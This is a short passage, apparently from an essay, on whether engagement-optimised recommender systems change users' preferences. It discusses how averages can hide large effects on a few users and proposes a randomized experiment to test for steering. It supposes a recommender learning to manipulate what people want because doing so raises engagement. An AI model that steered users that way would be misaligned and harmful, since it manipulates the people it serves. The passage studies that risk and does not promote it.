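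Averages can also hide large effects on a small share of people. Suppose a feed with a billion users shifted 2% of them, or 20 million people, by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged. The average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect Stray and colleagues detected with more than 9,000 people.

These experiments compared existing rankings or ones that researchers had designed. None tested whether a recommender trained for long-term engagement learns to steer people because doing so increases engagement. The experiments also mostly measured political attitudes, which people may hold more firmly than their tastes in music or videos.

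A company could test this more directly by randomly assigning some new users to a recommender trained for long-term engagement and others to one trained only for engagement at the next step. After a year, it could offer both groups the same varied selection of videos for a few months. If the groups still chose differently given the same options and information, the recommenders would probably have changed what users wanted.
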